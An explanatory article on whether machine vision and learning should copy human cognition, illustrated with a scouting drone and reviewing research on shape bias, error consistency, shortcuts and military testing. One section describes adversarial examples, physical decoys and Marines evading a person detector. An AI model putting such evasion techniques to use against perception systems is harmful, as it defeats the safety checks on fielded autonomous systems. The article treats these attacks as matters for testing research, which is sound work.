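# Should machine perception and learning be modelled on human cognition? What the differences mean for testing autonomous and military systems

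## What does it mean to model a machine on human cognition?

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions in its surroundings without continuous human control, such as a driverless taxi or a drone that finds its own way to a place and reports what is there. Human cognition is the set of processes by which people perceive, learn, reason and choose. Designers of intelligent machines have borrowed from it since the field began, and so have testers, for instance when they take a trained soldier's performance as the pass mark. Whether this is wise depends on which feature they borrow and for what purpose.

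Autonomy and artificial intelligence (AI) overlap but are not the same. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as delegating a task to a machine, and AI as a means of doing the task. An autonomous system may learn from data, follow rules that programmers wrote, or do both.

AI took its name from a 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College, where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented the Logic Theorist, a program that could prove elementary theorems of logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*, those present thought it a remarkable achievement. Newell and Simon were interested in how people solve problems, and their program used rules of thumb to search for proofs one explicit step at a time. For decades much of the field took a similar approach, in which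 programmers wrote down facts and rules and the machine drew conclusions from them. This worked less well for photographs than for logic, because nobody could write down the rules by which a person recognises a face. Networks that learn from examples took over such tasks, and they now underlie all general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts. The early programs resembled deliberate human reasoning, whereas today's networks are loosely inspired by nerve cells and follow rules that programmers do not write.

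### The parts of an autonomous system

Suppose an army builds an unarmed scouting drone that steers itself over an area, searches for armoured vehicles and radios their positions to headquarters.

Its sensors are a camera, a thermal imager, a satellite-navigation receiver and a battery gauge, all of which deliver numbers. Perception is the step that turns these numbers into a judgement about what is there, such as "vehicle, moving north". People do this so easily that they hardly notice doing it. Engineers have to build every stage, from photon counts to a labelled object at a given distance and bearing, as Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, point out. (Their employer, the Institute for Defense Analyses, is a non-profit research body that works for the US government.)

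The world model is the drone's internal description of its surroundings and of itself, which it uses to predict and plan. It might hold a map, the drone's position, its remaining battery charge, and every vehicle found so far with its last known speed and heading. If a vehicle heading north at 30 kilometres an hour disappears behind a wood one kilometre long, the drone can use the world model to predict that it will come out at the far end in two minutes. Designers decide in advance what kinds of entry the model can hold, and this limit is easy to overlook. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose world model has no place for temperature or recent weather. The car may brake badly on ice even if every entry in its model is true.

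An objective function is the number that training or planning makes as large as possible. When it scores actions, engineers call it a reward function. The drone might, for example, earn 10 points for each armoured vehicle it reports correctly, and lose 5 for each false report and 1 for each minute in the air. Its camera picks up a shape under some trees, and the perception system estimates a 60 per cent chance that it is an armoured vehicle. Reporting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points on average. Flying closer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, less the flying time, assuming that the drone can then identify the shape with certainty and sends no report if it isn't a vehicle. Flying closer is therefore the better choice if the detour takes one minute, when it is worth 5 points, but not if it takes three minutes, when it is worth only 3.

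The policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation, and the action (a turn, a climb, a radio message) is what finally affects the world. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the general problem in its standard form. The task is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0 to T.

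Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action the policy picks, and r is the reward function. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. (The sum about the haystack left it out.) E is the average over all chance outcomes. A drone can solve this problem in different ways that could look the same from the ground. While flying, it might search through possible flight paths, using the world model to predict where each would lead. Or it might choose actions without searching, using a network trained by long trial and error before delivery to go straight from situation to action.

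The parts of a system can also use different technologies. The Department of Defense describes a ground vehicle in which a trained network interprets the video, a rule-based program plans the route, and another component combines their outputs to steer and brake. So it makes sense to consider human-likeness one part at a time.

### Neural networks and distribution shift

The drone's perception system today would probably be a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units that pass numbers forward through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. To train it, engineers collect millions of photographs that people have labelled "armoured vehicle" or "no armoured vehicle". For each photograph, an algorithm compares the network's answer with the label and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Engineers do not specify features, such as a gun turret,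 for the network to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the first layers of an image network may come to respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers to combinations of them such as faces or whole objects, as a by-product of reducing error.

What the network can do after training depends on what the photographs contained. Sparrow and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only pictures of cats show house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly on cougars, even though its design and code contain no errors. This problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, which are then "out of distribution". If the army photographed its training vehicles in summer, on open fields, then snow is a distribution shift for the drone, and so is camouflage netting. In war, an opponent has a reason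 to cause such shifts. Dupoux and colleagues, who use the term "domain mismatch", argue that a bigger training set cannot by itself solve the problem, because the world keeps changing and producing rare cases.

### The OODA loop, and a sequence for machines

Soldiers have their own account of how people make decisions in combat, called the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who had flown fighters. For example, a human scout on a hill notices dust on a road. She interprets it using her training, her map and what the enemy did yesterday. She decides to report it and move, then does so, and the result gives her something new to observe. Boyd called the interpreting step "orient", and much of the difference between a good scout and a poor one is in how well they do it.

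The Department of Defense now also applies the loop to machines, chiefly as a framework for testing. In a drone, observing means converting signals into digital data, and orienting means comparing the data with the world model and the mission settings. Deciding means using an algorithm to choose between courses of action. Orienting and deciding take place entirely inside the computer, and only observing and acting involve the physical world.

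Sparrow and colleagues prefer a shorter sequence: perceive, reason, select. They avoid "decide" for the last step because a machine makes decisions at every step. A person who says "I see a brown dog" feels that they are simply seeing it, although the brain identifies "brown" and "dog" late in its processing. A machine needs an explicit or learned procedure to determine whether a signal indicates an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are. Any of these steps can fail, and the failures may look alike from outside the system.

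They illustrate this with a 2018 crash in which a driverless car that Uber was testing struck and killed a pedestrian at night. Writing before the investigation had finished, they listed faults that would each have produced the same result but needed a different repair. The car's perception system might have classified the pedestrian as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position relative to the road. Its reasoning system might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or the car might have identified the danger correctly but left the braking to the human safety driver, because its designers wanted to avoid constant false alarms.

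Describing the machine and the scout in the same terms does not show that they think alike. "Observe, orient, decide, act" describes jobs that almost any controller has to do, and even a thermostat can loosely be said to do all four. The boundaries between the jobs may also be artificial. Sparrow and colleagues concede that perceiving, reasoning and selecting are not cleanly separated in some AI methods, or in people in many circumstances.

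### Four claims about human-likeness

Modelling a machine on human cognition can mean making it work by human mechanisms, behave as people do, learn as people do, or meet a standard taken from human performance. Arguments often switch between these meanings. The drone example shows how much they differ.

A machine can copy some mechanisms of human cognition without matching humans in how it learns, what it can detect or how it is tested. Designers might give a drone a camera that is sharp only in the centre of its view, like the human eye, so that it has to glance from place to place, and a short-term memory with room for only a few objects. They may still train it in one batch on ten million labelled photographs, which is very different from how a child learns. Its thermal imager will let it report vehicles at night that no human scout could have seen. The army may accept or reject it on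 the number of false reports per flying hour, without testing any scouts for comparison.

A machine can behave like a human without working like one, and the most famous test in the field relies on this. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge should exchange typed messages with a person and a computer in separate rooms. The computer passes if the judge can do no better than chance at telling which is which, however it arrives at its answers. Engineers could apply the same standard to a drone by training it on old scouting reports until headquarters could not tell its messages, including their mistakes, from a scout's. If the army wanted a drone that made fewer mistakes than a scout, it might reject this one because of that resemblance.

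Turing also made a different proposal, which was to build "child machines" that would grow up by learning. Dupoux and colleagues now argue for this approach. Children choose what to attend to and switch between watching and trying things out, whereas AI models, in their view, learn "essentially nothing" once in service, and human experts have to rebuild them when conditions change. A drone built to their plan would begin with little knowledge, watch, experiment, and keep learning from mission to mission. It could do this with radar instead of vision, and could learn search patterns that no human scout has used.

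A drone with none of these likenesses can still be held to a human performance standard. Suppose it has only a radar set and a few fixed thresholds, and does not learn. The army can still rule that it enters service only if it finds at least as many vehicles as trained scouts find over the same ground. The Department of Defense lists human performance standards among its methods for evaluating test results. Judging machines by human tests dates back at least to the 1960s, when a well-known program solved geometric puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests. Newell held that AI should aim at machines that do well on such tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes AI as mainly concerned with building things that pass some test, sometimes a human one, and not with whether they process information as people do.

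Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook has a related and better-known scheme, in which AI may aim at systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The first two goals correspond to mechanism and behaviour. The scheme does not cover learning or the test standard separately, but it shows that a designer who gives up the human model can still aim for rational thought or action. For the drone, that would mean finding the policy that maximises J(π), even if it does not resemble human scouting.

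The machine's purpose matters as much as which human traits it copies. A drone meant to find what human scouts miss should not share their blind spots, but it needs those blind spots if the army wants it to play the enemy's scouts in an exercise.

People treat the four claims as one because in a person they are true together. A scout who passes the army's test learned as people learn, perceives by human mechanisms, and will still behave like a person next week in a different valley. The examiner can take most of this for granted with a scout, but not with a machine, which can pass the same test even if the other three claims are false.

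### Why armed forces need an answer

Somebody has to approve a machine after seeing it in only a few of the situations it will meet. Ordinary testing is enough for simple devices such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. The scouting drone is harder to test because weather, light, terrain, vegetation, civilian traffic, decoys and friendly units all affect what it perceives, and they combine. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios. Twenty factors with three settings each make about 3.5 billion combinations, and testing one a minute, day and night, would take some 6,600 years.

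A pollster can question a thousand voters and draw conclusions about millions because she knows what population she is sampling. Sparrow and colleagues argue that sampling fails for autonomous systems, since nobody is likely to know how often the machine will meet each situation, even without an adversary. The machine's responses are also highly nonlinear, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. Success in light rain and in heavy rain is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in moderate rain.

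Testers cannot try every condition, so they rely on assumptions about how a system works to predict its behaviour in the conditions they haven't tested. Armed forces already do this, sometimes with good reason. They field munitions after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million, or one in ten million, which no affordable number of trials could confirm. With human operators, the assumptions are mostly unstated. An examiner who has watched a scout identify tanks in sunshine does not check whether the scout can also identify a wet tank, or would report a tank painted on a barn door. The examiner relies on training and common sense to cover such cases, but Sparrow and colleagues warn that testers must explicitly establish how a machine will handle them once it takes over the task.

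A wrong assumption does more harm the more a machine is allowed to do. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The perception software of a scouting drone could be used in such a weapon with few changes. The harm also grows with the number of machines, because drones with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. A pattern of netting that hides a tank from one drone may hide it from a hundred, whereas a trick that deceives one human scout may not deceive another with different experience.

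## Do machines see as people do?

Whether netting that hides a tank from drones also hides it from a human scout depends on how similarly drones and people see. Psychologists and computer scientists have been measuring that similarity for about a decade, mostly with photographs of everyday objects. The best vision models now recognise objects in badly distorted images at least as well as people who get only a brief look. Models and people still tend to make mistakes on different images, although that gap has shrunk, and a few recent models have closed it on one task.

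### The standard experiment

A volunteer sees a picture on a screen for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and then picks one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock, oven or truck. The picture disappears before the volunteer's eyes can move around it, and the noise interferes with any further processing in the brain. This makes the volunteer's visual processing close to a single pass from eye to answer, which is also how an ordinary image network works.

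The network then classifies the same pictures. Many networks have a thousand narrow categories, including many dog breeds, so the experimenters merge these into the 16 categories the volunteers used.

Clear photographs are a poor test of whether machines see as people do. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time must agree on at least 90 per cent of the images, even if they never make the same mistake. They therefore used harder pictures in their benchmark, model-vs-human, which has 17 sets of images. In twelve sets the images are distorted, for example by added noise or inverted colours. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, pictures repainted in another style, and pictures whose shape and texture disagree. They compared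 52 models with small groups of people, usually four to six for each set.

### Shape and texture

Suppose an experimenter takes a photograph of a cat and repaints it with the skin of an elephant. Nearly everybody calls it a cat, but many networks call it an elephant. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and surface texture point to different answers:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

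The score excludes answers that match neither cue. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives the human value as 0.96. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a freely available network trained on about two billion web images and their captions, scores 0.60. ViT-22B, a much larger network from Google, scores 0.87. Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers turned into a classifier, scores 0.99, so a machine can rely on shape even more than people do. All three models date from 2023 or earlier. The scouting drone's score would matter because paint and foliage change a vehicle's surface far more than its outline.

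The shape bias score is less reliable than it looks. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that names the shape correctly on 80 per cent of images and the texture on 20 per cent has the same shape bias, 0.8, as one that manages only 8 per cent and 2 per cent. A model's score can also rise just because it has become worse at recognising texture. Many of the pictures are also hard to read. A keyboard given the texture of an elephant, for example, more or less disappears. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shapes and textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. This may partly explain the human shape bias of 0.96, since people can't choose a texture they can't make out.

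The score also depends on which answers the scorer allows. When Kim and colleagues let a group of convolutional networks (the older type of image network) use their full list of labels, the networks named the shape on 4 per cent of these pictures and the texture on 21 per cent. When the list was cut to the benchmark's own classes, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Those averages give a shape bias of about 0.16 with the full list and 0.40 with the shorter one. People favour shape more than most networks do, but shape bias is a poor scale for ranking networks.

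### Counting shared errors

A scout and a drone that are each right on 80 images out of 100 might fail on the same 20 or on 20 different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed to measure this with a statistic known as Cohen's kappa (κ). They called the result error consistency. It expresses how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

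κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Say the scout and the drone agree on 78 of the 100 images. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so chance agreement is 0.68. Then κ = (0.78 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.10 / 0.32 = 0.31. On the 22 images where they differ, each errs alone on 11. Since each errs on 20 images in total, both err on the same 9, compared with the 4 expected by chance.

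A κ of 1 means that two observers fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their errors are independent. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two observers are equally accurate, a value in between is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap. If the drone copied the scout's success or failure on 31 per cent of the images, and erred at random at its usual rate on the rest, the two would again share about 9 errors.

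Unequal accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose engineers improve the drone until it is right on 95 images. Even if the scout also fails on the five images the drone gets wrong, the two agree on only 85. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, so κ is at most 0.08 / 0.23 = 0.35. A drone that never errs would score 0, because it has no errors to share. A low κ can therefore mean that a machine fails on different images from people, or just that it fails on fewer. Klein and colleagues recommend making the images so hard that people get half of them right. κ then equals the copied share, whatever the machine's accuracy.

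κ is also a noisy measure. With 400 images and a true κ of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference the benchmark found between people and machines. Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per observer. When they added confidence intervals to the old results, the main finding still held, that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people. Most of the ranking of models did not hold, because every model's interval overlapped a neighbour's.

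### What happens when the machine gets a blurred picture

For a while Imagen held the record for error consistency, with a κ of 0.31. Some researchers thought its errors were human-like because it is a generative model. An ordinary classifier learns only to tell categories apart, while a generative model learns what whole images look like, well enough to produce new ones. If this explained the result, the human brain might rely on something similar.

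Wolff and colleagues noticed a more mundane possibility. Imagen first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They tested OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, which has no generative training, on blurred or shrunken versions of the test pictures, without retraining it. Their averages over the model-vs-human images are as follows.

| Observer | Error consistency with people (κ) | Shape bias | Accuracy |
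| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring alone raised κ from 0.28 to 0.37, well above Imagen's score, and brought shape bias to the human level. This undercuts the idea that generative training is what makes a model human-like. Wolff and colleagues explain the result by the eye, whose optics and first nerve cells pass on fine detail poorly, especially in a short glance. The amount of blur that worked best closely matches an older measurement of how well people detect detail at 200 milliseconds, and using that human curve itself as the filter gave a κ of 0.365. So a good part of the gap arose because the machine received a sharper picture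 than the volunteers' visual cortex did.

The blurred model was also less accurate, matching the human 0.72, but judging by the averages, this match can't be the main reason κ rose. Two observers with accuracies of 0.78 and 0.72 could reach a κ of 0.84, far above anything in the table, although the gap in accuracy may be larger within a single distortion. Wolff and colleagues still think there is a real trade-off between accuracy and human-likeness, because a machine that outperforms people has to use features that people do not use. They calculated that the highest possible κ on this benchmark is 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67, and that this maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

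The training method still makes some difference. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the network's design and data fixed and varied only the mixture of generative and ordinary training. On six tests of human-likeness, ranging from judgements of glossiness to error consistency, a mixture always did better than either kind of training alone. But even their best mixtures had a lower κ than Imagen. They give the human-to-human κ as about 0.39, a figure from the original benchmark, whereas Wolff and colleagues give 0.43. If the lower figure is used, the κ of the blurred OpenCLIP almost reaches the human level.

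### Measuring difficulty by what people find hard

An average over 17 sets of images mixes easy conditions with hopeless ones. The settings on a distortion are no help in separating them, because nobody can say what strength of noise corresponds to what strength of blur. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, solve this by letting human accuracy set the scale. They convert each accuracy a into its logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which stretches out the crowded region near 100 per cent, and then compute

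difficulty score = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on clear images) / standard deviation of the logits on clear images

On clear images, people's mean logit is about 2.14 (89 per cent correct), with a standard deviation of 0.28. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 70 per cent, a logit of 0.85, scores (0.85 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −4.6. Blur, noise and loss of contrast are all scored on this scale. The conditions fall into four groups, from practically clear to extreme. People are only guessing in the extreme group, so Xu and colleagues exclude it when comparing models.

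The study tested 31 models of three kinds: convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture; vision transformers, which cut it into patches and relate every patch to every other; and vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. On mildly distorted images, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. On severely distorted images, the errors of vision-language models and vision transformers were about equally human-like, and those of convolutional networks were much less so, with a κ close to zero under heavy blur or noise. (The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion all agree with the order given here.) A tester looking for the most human-like system might well choose a different one in thick fog than in light haze.

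People's errors also change as the distortion increases. They often give the same wrong answer when the distortion is mild, as if something in the picture misled them all, but their wrong answers differ when it is severe. One person's errors almost always predicted another person's better than any model's did, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to agreeing with people as much as people agree with each other. However, they did not test the large commercial models or try blurring the input.

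### Where machines now do better than people

Blur, noise and compression marks are common on the web, so the training data of a model that learned from billions of web images already includes them. Good results on such pictures no longer show that the model can handle a distribution shift. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore invented six distortions that hardly occur anywhere. They rebuilt pictures as mosaics of other pictures, covered them with stickers or geometric shapes, changed their brightness in a checkerboard pattern, broke them into bent vertical lines, or scrambled them like a faulty video signal. Nineteen students did 11,400 trials in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and cash bonuses for good scores.

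The best model beat the best person by a wide margin on the stickers, the geometric shapes and the checkerboards. They were about equal on the mosaics, the vertical lines and the scrambled pictures, though people still beat every model at the strongest setting of the vertical lines. The comparison takes the best of dozens of models for each distortion, which somewhat favours the models. Only a few years earlier, people had been far ahead on distorted images. Yet the errors people and models made had not become more alike, with κ between them ranging from 0 to 0.4, much as it had for older models. Li and colleagues suspect that the models draw on many cues, probably including the background.

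The best evidence on the largest commercial models comes from silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with ten people on 80 black silhouettes. The people averaged 72 per cent, and 34 of the models were more accurate. Only four of those 34 also agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another (κ = 0.489): Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.589, and three versions of GPT-5.

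Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are newer than Opus 4.6 and slightly more accurate on this test, yet their κ is only 0.329 and 0.389, so a newer version is not necessarily more human-like. The exact order of the models should be treated with caution, because eighty images are very few by the standard that Klein and colleagues set, and κ between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. The wider pattern, in which 30 models recognise silhouettes better than people but less like people, does not depend on any single comparison.

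A model that responds like people on one task does not necessarily do so on another. Athreya and Malladi also asked models to pick the odd one out of three coloured marks. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, chose the same mark as people 54 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for GPT-5.4 Pro and about 35 per cent for guessing. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that most kinds of error that earlier models made when describing whole scenes have faded. The kind that remains significant suggests that models sometimes rely on different regions of the image than people do.

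### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. If most of the army's photographs of armoured vehicles show churned-up mud, then mud is a shortcut for "armoured vehicle". Training does not favour the gun turret over the mud, because using either reduces the error of the drone's network. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many known failures of neural networks are symptoms of this one problem. They add that animals and students take shortcuts too.

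*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment showing that a system can score very well while relying on a shortcut. Each picture showed a figure made of straight black lines on a grey background, with loose bits of line around it as a distraction. In half of the pictures the main line formed a closed loop, and in the other half it had a gap. People are thought to tell the two kinds apart by following the line as a whole. They were right 88 per cent of the time, and a standard network trained on such pictures was right 99.95 per cent of the time.

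Funke and colleagues tested whether the network had really learned what "closed" means by changing the pictures in ways that would hardly trouble a person. The network still worked with curved lines and extra corners, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when they changed the colour or thickness of the lines.

Funke and colleagues trained a second network that could see only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, to find out how the task could be solved without following the line. It still scored close to 90 per cent. The distracting lines were all fairly long, so a short piece of line with a loose end nearly always belonged to an open figure, and such a piece fits inside a small patch. The full-sized network did well on a set of pictures that masked this unplanned clue and defeated the second network, so it did not rely heavily on the clue. The researchers had shown that at least one shortcut existed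 and that their full-sized network lacked a human grasp of the task in some respect, but they had not shown which features it used. They add that its failures do not prove that it had no concept of a closed figure at all.

A near-perfect score on photographs from the same source as the training set is therefore weak evidence of how the drone will perform in mud, dust or a different season. People looking for the shortcut by eye may also miss it, because they do not notice statistical regularities that they have no use for.

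### Adversarial examples, decoys and camouflage

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine misjudges it. The best-known kind is a photograph with pixel changes too small for people to notice that still change the network's answer. A network adds up evidence from the whole image, so many tiny changes can together outweigh the evidence from the object itself. Another kind looks like static or an abstract pattern to people, but the network assigns it to an everyday category with high confidence.

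The effect also occurs with physical objects. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology presented a 3D-printed turtle that a standard network classified as a rifle from almost every angle. People can also deceive a machine without using mathematics. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how US Marines tried to get past a system that engineers had trained to detect people. Some somersaulted towards it, some hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system had learned from Marines who were walking and detected none of them, whereas a human sentry would have found a moving cardboard box more suspicious than a walking man.

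Traditional camouflage and decoys are designed to fool people. Disruptive paint breaks up an outline because people rely on outlines, and an inflatable tank is shaped like a tank because an observer in an aircraft looks for that shape. How well either works on a machine depends on the features the machine uses. A network that relies on texture might miss a vehicle under netting even when a human scout could still see its outline clearly. An inflatable tank that would fool a human observer might not work against a thermal imager, because it is cold. The same object can therefore be a good decoy against people and useless against a machine, or the reverse. Error consistency measures how far the weaknesses of people and machines overlap on ordinary images, but not what an opponent could achieve by searching for weaknesses, which is a harder test than bad weather.

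Toughness against accidents is also no guarantee against deliberate deception. Training a network on pictures in many artistic styles makes it better at recognising distorted images, but Funke and colleagues think it unlikely to help against adversarial examples. An examiner who inspects the scene in person has a further difficulty, since a pattern that makes the drone misjudge a vehicle may look to the examiner like dirt or ordinary paint. (Whether copying human vision would make a machine harder to deceive is a question about design.)

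### Are the comparisons fair?

Chaz Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, objected in 2020 that many of these experiments treat a difference in performance as a difference in competence. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Somebody who can't repeat a sixty-word sentence after hearing it once still knows the language. People and machines work under different limits of eyesight, memory and time, so they may "perform differently despite similar underlying competences".

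Comparing people and machines on adversarial examples can be unfair, because a person can call an image static while a network has to choose from its list of labels. Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone tried to correct for this in 2019 by showing people such images and asking them to guess which label a machine had given. Their guesses were clearly better than chance. How much human and machine vision share is still unsettled because, as Funke and colleagues note, Dujmović and others found that the choice of images and labels has a large effect on the result. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) extends the argument to sound, using recordings that speech-recognition software accepts as commands and that people reportedly hear as noise. Listeners could not write down the words, but many could tell the recordings from similar sounds without speech, finish a familiar phrase that a recording began, and solve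 simple sums.

Images altered to fool machines can also mislead people who see them only briefly. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, then mostly at Google, altered photographs so that a group of neural networks misclassified them, and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The people also made more mistakes, and leaned towards the wrong answer that the alteration was meant to produce. When they had time to look, they could see what the pictures showed. Some errors thought to be unique to machines may therefore be errors that people also make at first glance, but correct by looking again.

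Building on this objection, Funke and colleagues advised experimenters to match the conditions for people and machines, and not to assume that the human way of doing a task is the only way. They also re-ran an earlier experiment on small cut-outs from photographs. People suddenly fail to recognise a cut-out when it shrinks slightly past a certain point, and machines had seemed to lack this sharp drop. But the earlier researchers had chosen cut-outs to suit people. When Funke and colleagues chose them to suit the machine, it showed a similar drop. Other researchers had concluded that judging whether two shapes are the same probably requires feedback connections like those in the brain, but Funke and colleagues found that networks without feedback could learn the task.

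The objection is right that a single gap in scores does not prove that machines see by different means. Perhaps its best support is the blurring study, in which the gap in error consistency shrank from 0.15 to 0.06 once the machine's input resembled what the human eye delivers in a quick glance.

This argument is weaker against the finding that people and machines make different errors. Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds, over ten times the usual viewing time, and used distortions that were new to both people and machines, but κ still did not exceed 0.4. Most of the models that Athreya and Malladi tested fell short of human agreement on plain silhouettes. Performance is also usually what counts for somebody deciding whether to field the drone, since a drone that misses a tank because of a new coat of paint has failed at its task, even though it may have a sound concept of a tank.

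Matching the conditions can also put people at a disadvantage they would not have in the field. Ollikka and colleagues reported in 2024 that people, given enough time, recognised objects in unusual poses better than the deep networks tested. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, because people then make too few errors to compare and begin to move their eyes around the picture. The human figures of 0.72 for accuracy and 0.43 for error consistency are for a viewing time of a fifth of a second. A scout who studies a hillside through binoculars for a minute will probably do better, and may make different mistakes.

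## How does machine learning differ from human learning?

A scout learns to recognise armoured vehicles from far fewer examples than a neural network needs. She picks many of the examples herself, keeps learning in the field, and usually copes better than a network when her unit moves from desert to snow. Machines have recently caught up somewhat on learning in the field, since some AI systems now improve by keeping notes, and one has edited its own weights. The difference in coping with new surroundings matters most to an army, as the US military found with Project Maven, its programme for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery.

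### How much data each needs

In 2023 the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, estimated that children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically needed a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

Vision is harder to compare because it isn't obvious what counts as one example. A child makes perhaps three glances a second, or about 240 million in five years of twelve-hour days. If each glance counts as one example, the two billion web images used to train OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 are only about eight times as many examples as a five-year-old has had. But the child looks at the same few rooms and faces repeatedly, and people name very little of what she sees. The network's images are far more varied, and all have captions.

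Military image networks also need labels. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to The Economist's review of a book about Maven, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). By contrast, an instructor can introduce a recruit to a new type of tank with a few photographs and a sentence about its turret.

Raw counts like these can mislead because a child does not start from nothing. Dupoux and colleagues point out that no animal begins life with a randomly connected brain, whereas engineers start a new network in roughly that state. Evolution shapes both the brain's initial wiring and the timetable of childhood. Babies are short-sighted and their muscles work in groups, which limits how much they have to make sense of at first. They also prefer to look at faces, apparently because they are born with a very simple detector for something like a dark T on a pale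 background. A count of the words a child has heard leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of selection that produced these traits.

Evolution explains part of the gap in data between people and machines, but probably not all of it. Machines also build on earlier learning. Engineers who want to recognise a new vehicle usually start with a network already trained on a large general collection of pictures, rather than with random weights, and fine-tune it on a smaller set of their own. People also inherit relatively little information. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the weights of a 27-billion-parameter language model fill about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Genes can pass on a layout and some rules for learning, but nothing like a library of scenes. Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing people and machines on something new to both, such as an unfamiliar video game,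 and counting how many attempts each needs.

### Who chooses the data

Dupoux and colleagues are more concerned with who runs the learning. They propose a machine that runs its own learning, as a child does, and has three parts called Systems A, B and M.

System A learns by observation. At six months babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones. By nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost the knack with monkeys. Nobody corrects them, and they seem to pick up the regularities in what they see. The machine version is self-supervised learning, in which a procedure splits each raw sample x into an input and a target. Training looks for the weights θ with which the network f predicts the target at the lowest average loss L, a number for how wrong a prediction is:

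θ* = the θ that minimises E[ L( f(x_input; θ), x_target ) ]

For a language model, the input might be the first six words of a sentence and the target the seventh. People have to choose the samples and how to split them into input and target, and the formula includes no way for the system to work out which sample would be most useful to see next. It is also hard to tell causes from coincidences, such as the mud around the tanks, from observation alone.

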